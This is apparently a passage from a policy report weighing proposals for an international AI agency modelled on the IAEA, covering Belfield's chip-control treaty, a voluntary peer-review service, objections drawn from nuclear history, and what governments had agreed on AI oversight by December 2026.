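Belfield's International AI Agency would check companies and their data centres directly rather than stopping at governments, although he considers this only a difference of degree from the Trager plan. The agency would set standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. He expects it to grow in stages. National institutes would test models and share their results through the Network, and governments would agree on standards at the AI summits. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether a company had published the documents it promised and whether independent testers' findings matched them. Next would come remote checks, which would use cryptography to show how a company had used its chips without revealing what it computed, and finally audits of data centres.

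The incentive would come from a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Countries that make advanced AI chips, or the machines that produce them, would refuse to sell large quantities to any country the agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks buyers could not get round this by stockpiling, because new generations make old chips uncompetitive within months or years. These chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so most of the electronics trade would continue. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start a register of chip owners. If chips went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

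Belfield thinks the agency would most likely consist of the United States and its allies, without China, because of general hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at American chip controls and Western fear of spying. He argues that his treaty would treat China better than the controls then in force, since China could regain access to chips by showing that its AI development met the standards. Chinese experts may not see this as generous. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a largely Chinese group for the World Internet Conference, criticises chip controls as the product of a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation.

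The chip sanction also misses the main target of a safety review. It works against countries that import chips, but the United States would be one of the countries withholding them. OpenAI or Anthropic would lose chips over a safety failure only if the US government decided to punish its own companies. Belfield proposes a domestic rule to do this, but it would depend on American law and work just as well without an international agency.

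Belfield assumed that leading models would arrive in big jumps every one or two years, which would keep the monitoring light. But in 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra within months of each other. He also describes IAEA safeguards as a way to check the safety of nuclear plants, which confuses the agency's two jobs.

### A voluntary review service

Several authors have proposed parts of a service modelled on the IAEA's safety work. Ho and colleagues propose an agency that would help governments apply its standards and could rely on self-reporting. Chesterman wants an agency that draws up safety standards, collects and shares information about uncontrolled AI systems and gives early notice of emergencies, though he also proposes a ban on some military uses. Backovsky and Bryson stress that staff must be independent enough to act as honest brokers. Belfield suggests giving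 the AI summits a permanent secretariat, which could check between meetings whether companies were keeping their promises.

These parts would form a small secretariat, perhaps in a neutral country as Erdélyi and Goldsmith suggest, with a list of reviewers from AI safety institutes, regulators and universities. A government would invite a team to examine its institute or regulator, or a developer on its territory that agreed to take part. The team would compare what it saw with published standards, write recommendations and return a year later.

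The service would need few people. Six missions a year, each with eight reviewers on site for three weeks, would take 144 person-weeks, or about three full-time jobs. Even if preparation and report writing tripled the work, the larger members of the Network could lend the staff.

A country that refused a review would suffer no penalty. The secretariat could publish a list of who had invited a team and when, and journalists or customers could draw their own conclusions. The plan's main weakness is that a developer with something to hide would stay off the list.

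The service could open without the consent of the United States or China, although it could offer little on the most capable models until one of them invited it. In the meantime, American and Chinese experts could serve together on teams visiting other countries, as they did at Shin Kori 2. Hatz cites a study by Ding (2024) of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical contact and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Joint AI missions would therefore do better to start with subjects such as alarm procedures and incident reports than with methods for controlling a model.

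| Question | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Voluntary service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews whom? | An international body certifies governments' regulation | An agency monitors companies and data centres, and certifies states | Foreign peers review an institute, a regulator or a consenting developer |
| Why join? | Access to members' markets | Access to advanced chips | Advice, credibility and fewer duplicate tests |
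| What happens on refusal? | Trade barriers | No large chip purchases | Nothing, apart from a gap in a public list |
| What must the United States do? | Create a regulator and let others judge it | Lead the chip controls and regulate its own companies | Nothing at first, but invite a team eventually |
| What must China do? | Seek certification or face barriers | Nothing; the agency probably starts without it | Nothing at first, but it could send reviewers |

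### Objections to copying the IAEA

Critics often say that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons before they founded the IAEA, whereas experts still disagree about the danger of AI. Wasil (2024) makes this point in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, noting that the bombs dropped in the Second World War had made the nuclear danger obvious. Belfield replies that the main governments already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing will supply the missing evidence. Brundage adds in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that almost nobody wants AI to escape control or make biological weapons easy to build. He thinks governments could negotiate minimum standards on that basis and audit everyone with very large amounts of computing power.

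Agreement on the danger may not be enough. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), as reported by Hatz, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that a comparable AI agreement is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like. This is a serious problem for plans to restrict who may build powerful AI, which require much more of governments than peer review does.

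In response to the objection that software leaves nothing to inspect, Brundage says an agency could probably follow the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, though following a thousand would be much harder. An agency might also fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature that slowed its research. Nuclear negotiators measure how long a country would need to build a bomb, and the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep that at about a year. Brundage warns that a dangerous change in an AI system might take hours or even seconds. He hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could help, but METR's experience of using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs shows that investigators would have to check the auditors too.

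Iran is the usual example of the IAEA's limits. Wasil recounts that the agency found Iran in breach of its obligations in the 2000s and reported it to the Security Council, whose sanctions helped lead to the 2015 agreement. The agreement weakened after the United States withdrew in 2018. When Brundage wrote, Iran was being bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings. Wasil describes a similar problem with chemical weapons, where the international body that enforces the ban suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2003, the IAEA's head contradicted the United States by telling the Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Backovsky and Bryson cite this as proof of the agency's independence, but the United States invaded anyway.

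These cases show that inspectors can establish facts without being able to make powerful states act on them. They all concern weapons, so they offer little evidence about whether safety advice works. Brundage counts it as a safety success that the world has avoided another accident on the scale of Chernobyl. No accident since has released as much radiation, but Fukushima also reached Level 7, and it happened after an IAEA review of Japan's regulator.

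The objection that an international agency would take too long to set up is better founded. The IAEA began operating twelve years after Hiroshima, and Backovsky and Bryson agree that AI cannot wait that long. Belfield notes that the model agreement for full safeguards inspections took about thirteen more years, but he replies that the work can proceed in small steps, some of which are already complete.

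The Global Partnership on AI shows how restrictive rules and membership disputes can hamper a voluntary body even when it starts quickly. France and Canada proposed it, and it opened in 2020. The first Trump administration insisted on a clause saying that the partnership would not develop high-level AI norms or policy. Bryson, one of the partnership's experts, and Backovsky write that for at least three years its steering committee read this so broadly that experts could not study AI governance at all. They also describe a Tokyo meeting where members spent much of their time trying unsuccessfully to persuade one country to admit another. A review service could avoid some of these problems by defining its task in its founding text and letting any government request a mission without a vote of the members.

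The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and checks it, which gives it a reason to play down the technology's dangers. Belfield deliberately copies this double role because the promise of shared benefits gives poorer countries a reason to join. The conflict would be milder in a review service that could not license or ban anything, but a reviewer might still soften a report on a government about to receive the agency's chips. Governments could reduce the problem by putting the money for shared benefits in a separate fund with its own board.

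### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United Nations already has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Neither can review a company or a regulator. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg et al., 2026) reports that Guterres also announced a Global Fund for AI at the Geneva meeting. Such a fund could one day provide the help that the IAEA offered its early members.

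At the end of the Barbados summit on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. These first steps resemble the IAEA's safety work more than its safeguards, but "oversight" could mean anything from invited reviews to compulsory inspection.

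The deadline was Guterres's own request. The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to write the framework.

The contest to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general has also brought in the nuclear comparison. Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat nominated by Tonga, said in September that the world should regulate AI like nuclear weapons and that the United States and China had to reach an agreement, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). Her comparison points towards arms control rather than safety review. Another candidate, IAEA head Rafael Grossi, has doubts about global control of AI. RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) presents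 his July interview as opposition to the idea, while Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Гросси сомневается в возможности глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026) calls him sceptical. He could doubt global control and still support voluntary review, which is a large part of his agency's work.

Neither of them was leading. In the Security Council's tenth informal vote, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica received eleven votes in favour and four against, according to leaked results reported in People's Daily Online's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Two of the votes against her came from permanent members, either of which could veto her.

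Russian support for a global agency is also uncertain. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, called an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He was not stating a government position.

China has publicly supported a larger role for international institutions. Beijing has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference report, which recommends a global framework centred on the United Nations. Such a framework would give China a seat that it doesn't have in the Network. But a government that favours a world body may still be unwilling to let foreign reviewers into its laboratories.

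Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

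| Forum | What governments set up or agreed | What someone only said or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | A scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Guterres: a framework with independent oversight within a year |
| Barbados summit | A call to invest in AI capacity in the Global South | Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley: participants want an initiative to keep frontier models under human control |
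| United States and China | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, announced in September | Trump: "joint guardrails"; Bessent: humans involved in military decisions |

None of the agreements in the middle column creates a reviewer, a standard for reviewers to use or a duty to admit one. A year is also very little time to found an agency, since more than three years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the IAEA starting work. Governments have moved faster on narrower tasks, and in 1986 they drafted and adopted the convention on reporting nuclear accidents in about four months. In Barbados, Guterres asked for more openness about serious AI incidents and near misses. A short treaty on reporting these, with a small secretariat that could also organise invited reviews, would be a more realistic aim for November 2027 than any of the larger agencies.
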